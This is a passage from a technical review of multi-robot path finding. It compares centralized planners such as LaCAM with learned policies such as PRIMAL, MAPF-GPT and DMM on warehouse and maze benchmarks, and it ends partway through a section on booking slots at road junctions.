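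Both companies simplify the problem before planning starts. Amazon's floor graphs can include one-way aisles. Stadie and colleagues mention established "highways" for Ocado's robots and a rule that moves idle robots off routes others need. Each Ocado robot occupies a single grid cell, which the company says reduces congestion.

Keeping people away from the robots matters just as much, because a central plan assumes that the controller has data on everything on the map. Ocado's robots drive on top of the storage stacks and bring bins to the people who pack orders, so packers don't need to walk on the grid. Amazon describes a newer robot, Proteus, as its first fully autonomous one, able to work around employees in "open and unrestricted areas". This implies that its other mobile robots work in restricted areas. The assumption becomes weaker as people and robots share more space. Ocado Group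 named the "increasing proximity of human and robot operations" as an emerging safety threat in its report for 2021.

Working warehouses also need a way to recover from a stop, which the standard path-finding model leaves out. The Ocado patent provides for commands that halt one robot, a group or the entire fleet, and it includes a recovery robot on the grid. Staff can take a faulty robot off the grid for repair while the others take over its work, but until then the controller has to route the fleet around it. Amazon says the advanced robotics at its newest type of warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, requires 30% more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering roles.

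## PRIMAL and its successors: robots that each follow a learned policy

Under Ocado's patented design, a robot that loses contact with the controller has to stop. PRIMAL replaces the controller with a neural network. Each robot carries a copy, which picks the robot's next move based on what is nearby. Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues introduced it in *PRIMAL* (2018), and it became a standard point of comparison for later learned policies.

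### How PRIMAL learns

A PRIMAL robot sees a square of 10 × 10 cells around itself. Its network receives this view as four grids, which mark the obstacles, the other robots, those robots' goals and the robot's own goal. Because the robot's own goal usually lies outside the view, the network also receives the direction and distance to it. The network outputs a probability for each of the five possible moves. The robots exchange no messages.

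Half of the training used reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out moves and shifts towards those that earn more reward:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moving one cell | −0.3 |
| Waiting away from the goal | −0.5 |
| Waiting on the goal | 0 |
| Colliding with another robot | −2 |
| Waiting on the goal while blocking another robot | −2 |
| All robots on their goals at once | +20 |

Without the blocking penalty, robots drove to their goals and never left, even when they shut others out. A robot loses 0.6 points by stepping off its goal and back on, but nothing by staying. The team bonus is often too far off to change this, because training discounts future rewards by 5% per step, so 20 points due in 100 steps count for only about 0.12 now. With the penalty, a robot loses 2 points for each step it blocks another. To detect blocking, the training program computes a robot's shortest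 path with and without the parked robot, and applies the penalty if the parked robot adds more than 10 steps.

The other half of the training used imitation learning, in which the network copied an expert called ODrM*. ODrM* is a central planner that sees the whole map and plans robots jointly only where their paths conflict. The network learned to predict ODrM*'s move for each robot from that robot's local view. Sartoretti and colleagues also favoured small, cluttered training maps, because robots on open maps rarely got in each other's way. Leaving out the penalty, the demonstrations or the choice of maps made the policy worse.

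### Where PRIMAL worked and where it failed

On an empty map of 160 × 160 cells, PRIMAL had a near-perfect success rate with up to 1,024 robots, while the central planners in the test struggled with more than 100. On a medium-sized map with few obstacles, it solved more than 60% of instances with 512 robots, while the other methods did poorly. On a small map crowded with obstacles, it began to fail with more than 8 robots, while ODrM* could handle up to 64. In these failures, most robots usually still reached their goals quickly and only a few got stuck.

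PRIMAL's paths were sometimes more than twice as long as the planners'. Part of the difference comes from a stricter movement rule that forbids a robot from following directly behind another.

The policy also needed a change to its input to succeed on large maps. It had trained on maps at most 70 cells wide, and at first it performed very poorly on maps of 80 cells or more. It improved greatly once the experimenters capped the distance to the goal at 75 in the network's input, which kept that value from going far above those seen in training.

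These results are now mainly of historical interest because they predate PIBT and LaCAM, which are much faster. The comparison was with Conflict-Based Search, ODrM* and ORCA (a reactive rule for avoiding collisions).

### Messages between neighbours

Several successors let the robots communicate. One of them, DHC (2021), also gives each robot a map of which moves bring it closer to its goal, instead of a single prescribed route. Its extension, DCC, reduces the number of messages. According to Giuffrida (2023), in *An empirical comparison of multi-agent path finding algorithms*, a DCC robot contacts a neighbour only if that neighbour's presence would change the robot's own choice of move.

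SCRIMP, from 2023, shrinks each robot's view to 3 × 3 cells but lets robots exchange messages across the whole team. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, learns how much weight to give each message. When robots claim the same cell, a learned tie-break with a random element determines which one gets it. Control remains decentralized, but a SCRIMP fleet depends on a working communication network almost as much as Ocado's robots do.

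### A route planner with a learned driver

Some robots, such as delivery robots in a hospital, cannot count on a steady connection. *Learn to Follow* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2023) introduces Follower, a lifelong method for such settings. The robots exchange no messages. Each has the full floor map but sees other robots only within 11 × 11 cells. A conventional search plans its route, and a learned policy steers it to the next waypoint and around other robots. The policy learns without an expert, using only a reward of 0.01 for each waypoint reached.

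The search avoids places where robots tend to gather. It sets the cost of entering cell c at time t to

cost(c, t) = M / d(c) + n(c, t).

Here d(c) is the average distance from c to all cells reachable from it, and M is the largest such average on the map. Central cells have a small d(c), so their cost is high. The last term, n(c, t), is the number of time steps at which the robot has seen another robot in c since it last reached a goal. If M is 40 and a central cell has an average distance of 20, the cost of entering it is 2. The cost rises to 5 after the robot has seen other robots there at three time steps.

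This count helps the robot plan around jams. If another robot stands in a cell for ten steps, that cell's cost rises by ten, and the next search can return a path that detours by about ten steps to avoid it. When Skrynnik and colleagues removed either the count or the learned policy, congestion kept growing and throughput became very low in runs of up to 10,000 steps. With both, throughput levelled off.

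### Imitation on a large scale

MAPF-GPT is a transformer trained on a billion examples, each pairing a robot's local view with the move that LaCAM* chose for it. The view covers 11 × 11 cells and includes path lengths to the goal as well as nearby robots' positions, goals and recent moves. MAPF-GPT uses no reinforcement learning, separate route planner or messages between robots.

Pure imitation has a weakness known as distributional shift. The examples show only situations that LaCAM* gets into. A policy that makes a small mistake can end up in a situation it has never seen, where it is more likely to make another. Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning*, reduce this problem by looking for the policy's own mistakes:

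1. Let the current policy drive 32 robots on a new map, and save the configuration every 16 steps.
2. Give LaCAM* two seconds to plan from each saved configuration to the goals. The cost of these plans should fall as the robots make progress.
3. Find the stretch with the largest rise in cost. If the rise is more than 3, give LaCAM* ten seconds to find a better plan from the start of that stretch.
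4. Add the first 32 steps of this plan to the training data, and continue training on a mix of old and new examples.

The resulting model, MAPF-GPT-DDG, has 2 million parameters. It clearly outperformed the 85-million-parameter MAPF-GPT on mazes and a warehouse map, and did about as well on two other types of map. DAgger, an older method that collects only the expert's next move in each situation, did worse than continuing to train on the original data. Andreychuk and colleagues suspect that stuck robots need a whole sequence of correct moves to get free.

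They also ran the model on an empty map of 2,048 × 2,048 cells, with goals at most 64 cells away. In one run, all 524,288 robots reached their goals. With 1,048,576 robots, 99.9% did so within 512 steps, and roughly a thousand did not. Each decision took about 0.16 milliseconds regardless of fleet size, but the largest run still took a day because the robots' decisions together required almost three minutes of computing time per step.

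SILLM applied imitation learning to lifelong tasks with up to 10,000 robots, as many as in the largest instances of the League of Robot Runners.

### A learned policy for the whole floor

*RAILGUN* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that is learned but centralized. A network that takes in a list of robots needs a larger input for a larger fleet, so RAILGUN treats the floor as an image instead. For every cell, its network outputs the probabilities of the five moves, and a robot in that cell draws its move from them. The same network can therefore handle any number of robots, and its running time depends on the size of the map. The network was trained on LaCAM's plans for 180 mazes of 32 × 32 cells, with up to 128 robots.

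### Why learned fleets jam

A partial view can lead robots into a conflict that they notice too late. Suppose two robots start at opposite ends of a corridor 20 cells long, and each sees five cells ahead. They first see each other after seven steps, and by then one of them has to back all the way out. A central planner would have held one of them at the entrance. Sartoretti and colleagues mention a related case, in which a robot cannot tell that a long hallway is a dead end. A full floor map, such as Follower's, would show the robot the dead end, but it would not show an oncoming robot.

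When the two robots meet, they also have to agree on which one gives way. He, Duhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* that shared networks make this harder. Robots with the same network tend to behave alike, and they often behave selfishly because training rewards each for its own progress. In a symmetric situation, both may push forward or both hold back. Random choices can break the tie, but a robot that chooses again at every step may reverse its decision. In their later work on PRIMAL3, He and colleagues name this as a cause of hesitation and oscillation at bottlenecks.

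Unlike LaCAM, none of these policies keeps a record of the fleet's past configurations, so nothing prevents the fleet from returning to one that has already failed. Some have a limited memory. The networks of PRIMAL and Follower carry information from step to step, and MAPF-GPT receives recent moves as input. To discourage oscillation, PRIMAL's training program barred robots from stepping straight back to the cell they had just left. That rule shaped what the network learned, but the fleet as a whole can still repeat a configuration.

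Crowding makes all of this worse, especially if it exceeds the crowding in training. Sartoretti and colleagues trained PRIMAL with eight robots per map and found that it did worse as more robots came into view. They expected varying the team size in training to help.

### Proposed repairs

The SYLPH method (He, Duhan and colleagues, 2024) lets identical robots take on different roles. Each robot predicts which other robot will affect its path most and chooses how much weight to give that robot's reward relative to its own. It expresses this weight as an angle, from 0 degrees (selfish) to 90 degrees (altruistic). The robot's movement policy depends on its angle, and neighbours can see each other's angles. In a corridor, one robot can therefore become more willing to yield while the other goes ahead, and they can swap roles in the next conflict. In experiments, SYLPH outperformed other learned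 methods on random maps, mazes and maps with rooms.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three general strategies: preventing deadlocks, avoiding them, and detecting them to recover. PRIMAL's blocking penalty and SYLPH are both meant to make jams less likely. With lock detection, the system changes the rules after a jam occurs, for example by calling a planner. Sartoretti and colleagues suggested using a planner for the last few robots in PRIMAL, since it can easily route them once most of the others have reached their goals.

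Deciding when to call the planner is harder. In the PRIMAL experiments, the test program ended an ORCA run early if every robot had been stuck for 120 seconds of simulated time. This test misses livelocks and, like RHCR's usual progress test, local jams. An earlier hybrid method calls the planner M* as soon as the learned policies conflict. He, Duhan and colleagues consider this to require a great deal of computation, because M* computes complete paths for all robots each time.

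### What is proved

In these experiments, simple rules outside the network prevent many collisions. A PRIMAL robot that picks an invalid move stays where it is. In the Follower tests, when several robots choose the same cell, one moves and the others wait. Real robots need a collision shield to enforce such rules, but a shield that works one step at a time can let the same robot be blocked repeatedly.

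There is no comparable guarantee of liveness. Skrynnik and colleagues state that neither Follower nor any other learned MAPF solver they know of guarantees completeness. If the policy always gives every move some probability, a fleet might eventually escape a jam by chance, but an operator would have no useful limit on how long that takes. The success rates are therefore measurements that apply to the maps, fleet sizes and time limits tested. Follower's tests also assume an accurate map, exact positions and synchronized moves, much as a central plan does.

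### Learned policies and planners in warehouses

Researchers train most learned policies on random maps, so Giuffrida, Basilico and Amigoni (2025) tested several on warehouse maps in *An empirical evaluation of learning-based multi-agent path finding algorithms in warehouse environments*. They conclude that some find paths nearly as good as those of planners and need little computation.

Giuffrida's earlier thesis on the same question gives results for three maps, with up to 256 robots and no retraining. SCRIMP solved almost every instance and had trouble only with 256 robots. DCC did well on the small map of 15 × 15 cells but much worse on the two maps of 50 × 55 cells. With eight robots between long shelves, SCRIMP needed 71.4 steps on average until the last robot arrived, Conflict-Based Search 70.7, PRIMAL 199.3, and DCC 255.1, just under the limit of 256. PRIMAL had the lowest success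 rate but was the only learned policy without collisions.

The planners in the thesis were Conflict-Based Search, an improved version of it, and ODrM*, all of which searched for the lowest sum of costs. The result therefore shows that SCRIMP's paths can be nearly optimal, but not how it compares with a fast planner such as LaCAM. Tang and colleagues made that comparison for RAILGUN and other learned policies on a different warehouse map, with a limit of 128 steps. The table gives the share of instances in which every robot reached its goal:

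| Robots | LaCAM | RAILGUN | DCC | SCRIMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 83% |
| 64 | 100% | 98% | 86% | 17% |
| 96 | 100% | 75% | 73% | 0% |
| 128 | 100% | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| 160 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 192 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The time limit was not especially tight, since LaCAM brought all 192 robots to their goals in 64 steps on average. RAILGUN sees the entire floor, so a partial view cannot explain its failures. It imitates LaCAM's moves but lacks the search that lets LaCAM recover from a bad move.

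SCRIMP's results vary widely between studies. Andreychuk and colleagues also used the warehouse map from this benchmark, and there SCRIMP did best of all the learned policies they compared. The results may differ because of SCRIMP's tie-break between robots that claim the same cell, since a test program that replaces this step with a simpler rule would change the method. An operator should therefore not rely on a single published ranking.

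In lifelong tasks, how a learned policy compares with a planner depends on how much time the planner gets. Skrynnik and colleagues compared Follower, a learned policy, with RHCR and PIBT on a warehouse map from the original RHCR experiments. With up to 128 robots, RHCR had clearly higher throughput than Follower, whether it had one second or ten to plan. With 160 and 192 robots, the throughput of the one-second version dropped sharply, below Follower's. PIBT ran fastest but had the lowest throughput overall. Even a smaller version of Follower, with 3,678 parameters and half an hour of training, had higher throughput than one-second RHCR when there were 160 robots or more.

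Müller studied deadlocks among mobile robots in warehouses and factories. He designed seven grid layouts in which deadlocks can occur, including narrow corridors, two warehouses and a production floor, and varied features such as the number of robots and their starts and goals. He trained policies with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, and compared several ways of training and running them. The policies did best when they were trained centrally with information from all robots but each robot then decided for itself. He also tested the approach in separate simulation software with continuous space.

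These policies outperformed rule-based methods in complex, congested layouts. In simpler layouts, or where robots had plenty of room, the rules remained competitive because they need less computation. In the PRIMAL results, learning did best on open maps and worst on crowded ones, but the two findings are compatible because they compare learning with different methods. Müller compares learned policies with fixed rules, which cannot adapt to a jam, while PRIMAL's main rivals were planners that search for a way out for all the robots together. PRIMAL's advantage on open floors was that it avoided the planners' long computing times, which simple rules also avoid.

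## DMM: a learned policy for a million robots

In October 2025, Jain and colleagues wrote that the leading search-based planners clearly outperform learned policies in every respect, including scale. In September 2026, Vyaltsev and colleagues introduced DMM (Decentralized Master-Mind), a learned policy that solved more instances of a standard benchmark than any planner in their tests and guided over a million simulated robots through mazes. Those results depend on a collision shield that used the positions of the whole fleet in the experiments.

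### The evidence for search

Jain and colleagues singled out lacam3, the re-engineered version of LaCAM. As evidence they cite a benchmark of learned policies and the original MAPF-GPT paper, both by researchers who later worked on DMM, so the judgment did not rely only on people who build planners. They also cite Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues (2024), who concluded in *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* that learned methods need a lot of data and complex models but still do worse than LaCAM. In a 2025 re-evaluation of large neighbourhood search, Tan, Luo and colleagues likewise found that learned methods had no clear advantage over simple hand-written rules.

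Veerapaneni and colleagues explain that on a known grid, a planner can compute the exact distance from every cell to every goal, which is already very good guidance. They found that learned policies can beat some search methods when the distances are inexact.

Speed was another problem. The smallest MAPF-GPT model took 50 milliseconds to choose one step for 128 robots, so 100 steps would take five seconds. LaCAM* can find a first plan for a fleet of similar size within milliseconds.

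### LaGAT: a learned guide inside LaCAM

Jain and colleagues' method, LaGAT, combines the two approaches. LaCAM still searches over configurations and PIBT still proposes each next one, but a small neural network, MAGAT+, ranks each robot's possible next cells, replacing the usual ranking by distance to the goal. Nearby robots pass messages through three layers of the network. The network takes at most 5 milliseconds per step for 128 robots.

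MAGAT+ first learns from lacam3's solutions to 21,000 small instances, then trains for another four to eight hours on 1,000 instances from the map where it will be used. LaGAT is therefore specific to one map, which is acceptable for a warehouse whose layout rarely changes.

The network always gives the same ranking in the same situation, so a bad ranking can send a robot back and forth between two cells. LaGAT checks for this during the search:

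1. Compare each new configuration with those a few steps earlier on the same path.
2. Flag any robot that is away from its goal, in the same cell as before, and has the same robots next to it.
3. Return to the earlier configuration and switch off the network's guidance there for the flagged robots. PIBT then ranks their cells by distance.
4. Discard the constraints already tried at that configuration and resume the search from it.

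Each robot can lose its guidance only once per configuration, so the search can discard constraints only a finite number of times. LaGAT therefore remains complete, like LaCAM.

In crowded warehouses, mazes and rooms, LaGAT's first plans were much more efficient than lacam3's, and they remained more efficient after both programs used the rest of a 30-second limit to improve their plans. On the most crowded map with random obstacles, LaGAT solved 30 of 32 instances and lacam3 solved 24. The advantage disappeared on large open maps, where lacam3's first plans were already close to optimal. Jain and colleagues recommend LaGAT for small, cluttered and crowded maps.

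### Two correct policies that collide

LaGAT's search can backtrack from a bad joint move, but a decentralized fleet has to get the move right when it acts. Vyaltsev and colleagues show that most learned policies have a built-in problem with this, even if training works perfectly.

Take the corridor from the first section at the moment when A is in cell 2, B is in cell 4, and the cell beside the bay is free. Either robot can go while the other waits. Suppose the expert that the robots imitate picks each solution half the time:

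P*(go, wait) = P*(wait, go) = 1/2.

Each robot, considered alone, should learn to go half the time. If both robots learn this exactly and then sample their moves independently, each of the four combinations has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. They collide a quarter of the time and both wait another quarter, so half of the joint moves fail.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much information is lost when one probability distribution stands in for another. Here it is

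1/2 · log((1/2) / (1/4)) + 1/2 · log((1/2) / (1/4)) = log 2,

or one bit. The missing bit is the answer to the question of who goes first.

The general proposition covers any number of robots. Let A be the expert's joint move, A_i the move of robot i, X the information that all robots have together, X_i the part that robot i has, and X_−i the rest. Each robot draws its move from its own policy q_i(A_i | X_i). Even with the best possible policies, the expected divergence from the expert is

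min E[ D( P*(A | X) ‖ ∏ q_i(A_i | X_i) ) ] = TC(A | X) + Σ I(A_i ; X_−i | X_i).

TC, the total correlation, measures how strongly the robots' moves still depend on one another once all the information is known. I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the other robots' information would help predict robot i's move, beyond what that robot already knows. In the corridor, both robots know the whole situation, so the mutual information is zero, while the total correlation is log 2.

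The proof uses the fact that the logarithm of a product is a sum. The divergence therefore equals the sum of the robots' prediction errors (their cross-entropies) minus the entropy of the joint move. Each cross-entropy is the sum of a learning error, the mutual information above, and the uncertainty that would remain about that robot's move if everything were known. The sum of these remaining uncertainties minus the joint entropy is the total correlation. Better training can remove only the learning error. Ordinary messages can reduce the mutual information, but they don't remove the total correlation as long as each robot makes its final draw alone.

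This limits how closely the robots can imitate the expert, but they can avoid collisions without imitating it exactly. If A always went first, the robots would never collide here, yet their divergence from this expert would be infinite because they would never produce its other solution. A fixed right-of-way rule, such as PIBT's priorities, avoids the problem, but robots that all run the same network need something to tell them apart before they can follow such a rule.

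### Agreeing before moving

DMM lets the robots exchange their random choices before they act. Each robot sees 11 × 11 cells, including distances to its goal, and can exchange messages with up to 12 others within five cells. Its intent consists of five scores, one for each possible move. At every time step:

1. Each robot starts with a random intent.
2. It sends this intent to its neighbours, together with a message that the network has learned to write.
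3. The network combines the robot's view with the messages it has received and gives a probability for each move. The robot draws one move as a vote.
4. The robot shifts its intent a quarter of the way towards this vote.
5. After four rounds of steps 2 to 4, the robot makes the move with the highest score.

In the corridor, A may start with a slight preference for going. B receives this intent and becomes more likely to vote for waiting, which makes A more likely to vote for going. Either robot can end up going first, but their choices are no longer independent.

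Vyaltsev and colleagues trained DMM and three other policies on a similar corridor. LC-MAPF, an earlier policy from the same group, exchanges messages for several rounds but draws each move only once, at the end. HMAGAT passes messages within groups of robots. The table gives averages over five trained copies of each policy, with 1,000 joint moves per copy:

| Policy | One goes, one waits | Both wait | Collision |
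|---|---|---|---|
| DMM | 94.8% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| DMM without lasting expert help | 50.1% | 23.3% | 26.6% |
| LC-MAPF | 49.9% | 22.7% | 27.4% |
| MAGAT+ | 49.5% | 23.5% | 26.9% |
| HMAGAT | 50.3% | 22.5% | 27.1% |

Even without retraining, using more rounds raised the share of valid joint moves from 83.7% with two rounds to 99.6% with eight and 99.9% with twelve. Both solutions remained common, so the robots were not simply settling on one of them.

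The second row shows that the exchange alone is not enough. An untrained robot's votes are mostly noise, so its neighbours gain little from learning to use its intent. During training, the program therefore replaces votes with the expert's move, always at first and 80% of the time later. When the experimenters let this share fall to zero, the gain disappeared. With a final share of 20%, the robots made valid joint moves 68.5% of the time.

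After imitation, DMM trains by reinforcement learning. The program runs each scenario 24 times from the same initial intents and strengthens the votes from runs that scored better than the others. A run scores well if robots spend little time away from their goals and propose few blocked moves.

### Results without a shield

Vyaltsev and colleagues first tested the policies without a collision shield or a search, so the simulator resolved any collisions. This is the fairest test of DMM as a decentralized method. The maps were small, with at most 64 × 64 cells and 256 robots, although the policy had trained with no more than 32 robots.

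The larger DMM model solved all 128 instances with 192 robots in a warehouse, while LC-MAPF solved 93.8%. All the learned policies in the RAILGUN experiments had failed at that fleet size. With 256 robots on city maps, the larger DMM model solved 92.2% of instances and LC-MAPF solved 80.5%. DMM's plans had a median cost 0.6% to 10.2% higher than LaCAM*'s, depending on the type of map.

One version of DMM has the same basic network, number of parameters and training data as LC-MAPF, but skips the reinforcement learning. It generally did better than LC-MAPF, though in some settings only slightly. The corridor was designed to isolate a symmetric conflict, whereas robots on ordinary maps also face many choices with one clear answer.

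### How a collision shield works

Even with twelve rounds, one in a thousand joint moves in the corridor still failed. DMM has no hard rule against collisions, so a real fleet would need a shield.

Suppose robots A and B both propose to enter the same empty cell, and C proposes to enter the cell that B is leaving. The simplest shield cancels colliding moves, so A and B have to wait. It then checks again and cancels C's move too, because C would now run into B. If the robots propose the same moves at the next step, all three are stuck.

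Veerapaneni and colleagues replaced this rule with CS-PIBT, which uses PIBT as the shield:

1. Take the probabilities that the network assigns to each robot's five moves.
2. Turn them into a ranked list by drawing moves one after another, so that likelier moves tend to come first.
3. Let the robots choose in order of priority, with PIBT's usual pushing and backtracking.

If A has priority, it takes the empty cell. B tries its next choice, and if B leaves its old cell, C can move in. The result is always collision-free, because in the worst case every robot waits. Drawing the list at random worked much better than always putting the most likely move first. *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) follows the same approach and cites several recent systems that use it.

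CS-PIBT checks a single step, so it does not guarantee progress. Tang, Koenig and Bıyık (2026) point out in *Judgelight* that a robot can keep moving back and forth and still pass every such check. Their program edits finished plans so that a robot waits in a cell instead of leaving and returning to it, if waiting would not cause a collision. This reduced the number of moves by about 20%.

A shield also makes it harder to judge the policy behind it, because policies can rank differently with a shield than without one. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), the LC-MAPF paper, reports that the CS-PIBT shield helped most policies but made the largest MAPF-GPT model worse in mazes with few robots.

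### Checking for repeated states

DMM's main benchmark also used Repeat-State Escape, which adapts LaCAM's memory to a fleet that is already moving:

1. Store every configuration that the fleet has visited.
2. Before each move, check whether the shield's proposed configuration is already stored. If it is new, carry it out.
3. If not, go through the robots in order of priority. Find the first one that is away from its goal and would still have another option if its proposed move were forbidden.
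4. Forbid that move for this step, then ask the policy and the shield for a new proposal.
5. Once the fleet moves, drop the prohibition.

Unlike LaCAM, this method never returns to an earlier configuration to try something else. It also needs the position of every robot, because a robot that sees only 11 × 11 cells cannot tell whether the whole fleet has repeated a configuration.

Researchers disagree about whether CS-PIBT also needs central control. Veerapaneni and colleagues call it decentralized because only colliding robots have to coordinate, and *Work Smarter Not Harder* (2024) makes the same argument. Vyaltsev and colleagues call their own system centralized because both the shield and the repeated-state check use the configuration of the whole fleet. Robots could in principle run the shield by exchanging messages. But Vyaltsev and colleagues note that in a dense crowd, the possible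 conflicts can link the robots into one large group. Messages might then have to cross much of the fleet within a single time step.

The repeated-state check contributed almost nothing to DMM's results. With randomly drawn votes, the larger model solved 1,599 of 1,600 benchmark instances with or without it, while HMAGAT improved from 1,556 to 1,576 with the check. In this benchmark, DMM therefore depends on central information almost entirely through the shield.

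A detector can also work locally. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), robots follow a learned policy until one of them and a neighbour slow down without making progress. A planner then finds a short way out for the robots involved, while the others carry on. This raised the share of completed tasks from very low to nearly 100%.

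### The 1,600-instance benchmark

The MovingAI benchmark has 33 standard maps, each with 50 lists of starts and goals. Vyaltsev and colleagues used the largest number of robots available in each list, from 32 to 8,000. They left out one maze with passages a single cell wide, because no method had solved it in preliminary runs.

The main search-based rival was LG-LaCAM, which gives PIBT a short suggested path for each robot. *Local Guidance for Configuration-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) reports that this guidance cut the cost of LaCAM's plan by 38% on one maze. In the table, a method has the cheapest plan if no other method in the comparison found a cheaper one:

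| Method | Type | Solved | Cheapest plan | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMM, 3 million parameters | learned | 1,598 | 736 | 8.3 s |
| DMM, 0.8 million parameters | learned | 1,593 | not given | 2.3 s |
| HMAGAT | learned | 1,576 | not given | 48.1 s |
| LG-LaCAM | search | 1,569 | 698 | 5.6 s |
| LaGAT | search with learned guide | 1,543 | not given | 2.9 s |
| MAPF-LNS2 | search | 1,411 | not given | 8.4 s |

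The larger DMM model failed on only two instances, both on the same map. Its median cost was similar to LG-LaCAM's, at 0.1% and 0.3% above the lowest-cost plan found. LG-LaCAM did much worse on some mazes, rooms and game maps with narrow corridors. Its average cost was 21.3% above the lowest-cost plan, compared with 1.8% for DMM.

LG-LaCAM, LaGAT and MAPF-LNS2 had ten minutes per instance, while the learned policies had 5,000 steps with no limit on computing time. Every method stopped at its first valid plan. The median LG-LaCAM run used less than 1% of its ten minutes, and the experimenters had switched off the part of the program that would have used the remaining time to improve the plan. The plan costs therefore show only which method gives the best first plan, and an operator with ten minutes to spare might see a different ranking. The number of solved instances is stronger evidence,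 because LG-LaCAM had the full ten minutes for each instance it failed to solve. The comparison did not include lacam3 itself.

### A million robots in a maze

The largest tests used mazes of 2,304 × 2,304 cells, with four mazes for each fleet size. Vyaltsev and colleagues ran the smaller DMM model on four Nvidia H100 graphics processors and compared it with GPU-PIBT, a version of PIBT for the same hardware. Each run could last up to 32,768 steps:

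| Robots | DMM, steps to finish | DMM, total time | GPU-PIBT, robots on goal at the end | GPU-PIBT, total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 4,704 | 35 min | 98.9% | 7 min |
| 262,144 | 5,185 | 43 min | 97.8% | 10 min |
| 524,288 | 8,389 | 76 min | 95.5% | 22 min |
| 1,048,576 | 20,867 | 257 min | 89.2% | 134 min |

DMM brought every robot to its goal in all 16 runs, while GPU-PIBT did not finish any. In the largest mazes, an average of about 114,000 robots were not at their goals when GPU-PIBT ran out of steps.

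Both methods resolve conflicts with PIBT, so the comparison isolates the value of DMM's proposals over a ranking by distance. It is weaker evidence of how DMM compares with full search, because PIBT alone is incomplete and gets stuck in dead ends. Vyaltsev and colleagues did not run LaCAM or another full search at this scale.

The mazes were a much harder test than the empty map on which MAPF-GPT-DDG had run with a million robots. In the largest DMM runs, a step took 0.76 seconds on average, including 0.25 seconds for the shield. If real robots took a second to cross each cell, the computation could just keep up on average.

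### PRIMAL3 and the last few robots

PRIMAL3 came out a month before DMM. It pairs each robot with the one whose planned path conflicts most with its own, and with another that is heading the same way. During training, LaCAM3 takes over when the network's choice of action is uncertain. The shield is a version of CS-PIBT that also tracks how long each robot has been away from its goal, so that the same robot doesn't keep giving way to others. Replacing it with the ordinary PIBT shield lowered the success rate in mazes with 64 robots from 93.5% to 88%.

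He et al. tested fleets of 1,000 to 10,000 robots on maps with 20% obstacles. PRIMAL3 solved between 95% and 99% of instances at every size, while HMAGAT's success rate fell from 83.5% to 25% as fleets grew. This drop does not necessarily mean that HMAGAT coordinated worse in large fleets, because an instance counts as solved only if every robot arrives. If each robot independently fails with probability ε, a fleet of N succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.000146, which fits HMAGAT's results, this gives 86% for 1,000 robots and 23% for 10,000.

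PRIMAL3 also completed one run with 50,000 robots and one with 100,000. Its 95% success rate with 10,000 robots corresponds to a failure rate of about five in a million per robot. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would succeed about 60% of the time, so a single success is weak evidence of reliability. A fleet of a million would succeed less than 1% of the time. DMM succeeded in all four runs at that size, which suggests a much lower failure rate, although its robots had 16 times as many steps as PRIMAL3's had in the 10,000-robot tests.

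PRIMAL3 is not fully decentralized either. Its program chooses the pairs by comparing the planned paths of all the robots. Some of the network's inputs are counts of how many other robots a parked robot would cut off.

### How far learning has caught up

DMM solved more of the standard benchmark than the planners it was compared with, and its first plans had similar or lower cost, so the 2025 claim that search wins in every respect no longer holds. But He et al. write that search remains stronger in their tests. With 128 robots in a 32 × 32-cell maze, PRIMAL3 solved only about half of the instances. LaCAM3 and MAPF-LNS2 handled larger fleets in that maze than any of the learned policies tested, which did not include DMM.

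Search planners have also improved since DMM appeared. *Goal-Branching LaCAM* (Chang and Harabor, 2026) addresses jams in which several robots have to move away from their goals at once. Standard LaCAM finds such moves only by trying constraints one robot at a time. When PIBT's step leads back to a known configuration, the new planner gives a blocking robot a temporary goal elsewhere. The robot keeps this goal until the robot it was blocking makes progress or 64 steps have passed.

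In mazes and rooms with 60% to 90% of the free cells occupied, this raised the share of solved instances from 44% for LaCAM* to 89%. On instances that both solved, its solution costs were 15% to 22% higher. When a robot is jammed, LaGAT switches off its learned guide, which returns the robot to PIBT's usual preferences. Chang and Harabor's method instead tries several new destinations. If none works, the planner can still use LaCAM's constraints, so it remains complete.

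DMM has no such guarantee. If its fleet stops making progress, an operator cannot tell whether more steps would help. Veerapaneni and colleagues showed in 2024 how to add the guarantee by running LaCAM on top of a learned policy, as LaGAT now does, but the fleet would then need a central planner again.

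## Road traffic: reserved junction slots and learned driving

Cars on a public road have many owners, and most still have human drivers, unlike the robots in the previous sections, which belong to one operator and run on a known floor. Researchers have applied central planning mainly to junctions, where paths cross, and learned driving to motorways, where a few automated cars can steady the traffic behind them.

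### Booking a slot in the junction

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, replace the traffic light with a program called an intersection manager. It divides the junction into a grid of cells and takes bookings for them:

1. An approaching car sends its expected arrival time and speed, its lane and turn, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
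2. The manager simulates the crossing and notes which cells the car would cover at each moment. It tries a crossing at full acceleration first, then one at constant speed.
3. If another car has already booked one of those cells for the same moment, the manager refuses. Otherwise it books the cells and sends the car the speed profile it has to follow.
4. A car without a booking slows down and asks again. It may not enter until it has one.

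For example, a junction might have four cells, NW, NE, SW and SE, with traffic driving on the right. Car A drives east through SW and SE, and car B drives north through SE and NE. Car A requests its slot first.

| Time | A's booking | B's first request | B's second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SW | | |
| 2 | SE | SE (taken) | |
| 3 | | NE | SE |
| 4 | | | NE |

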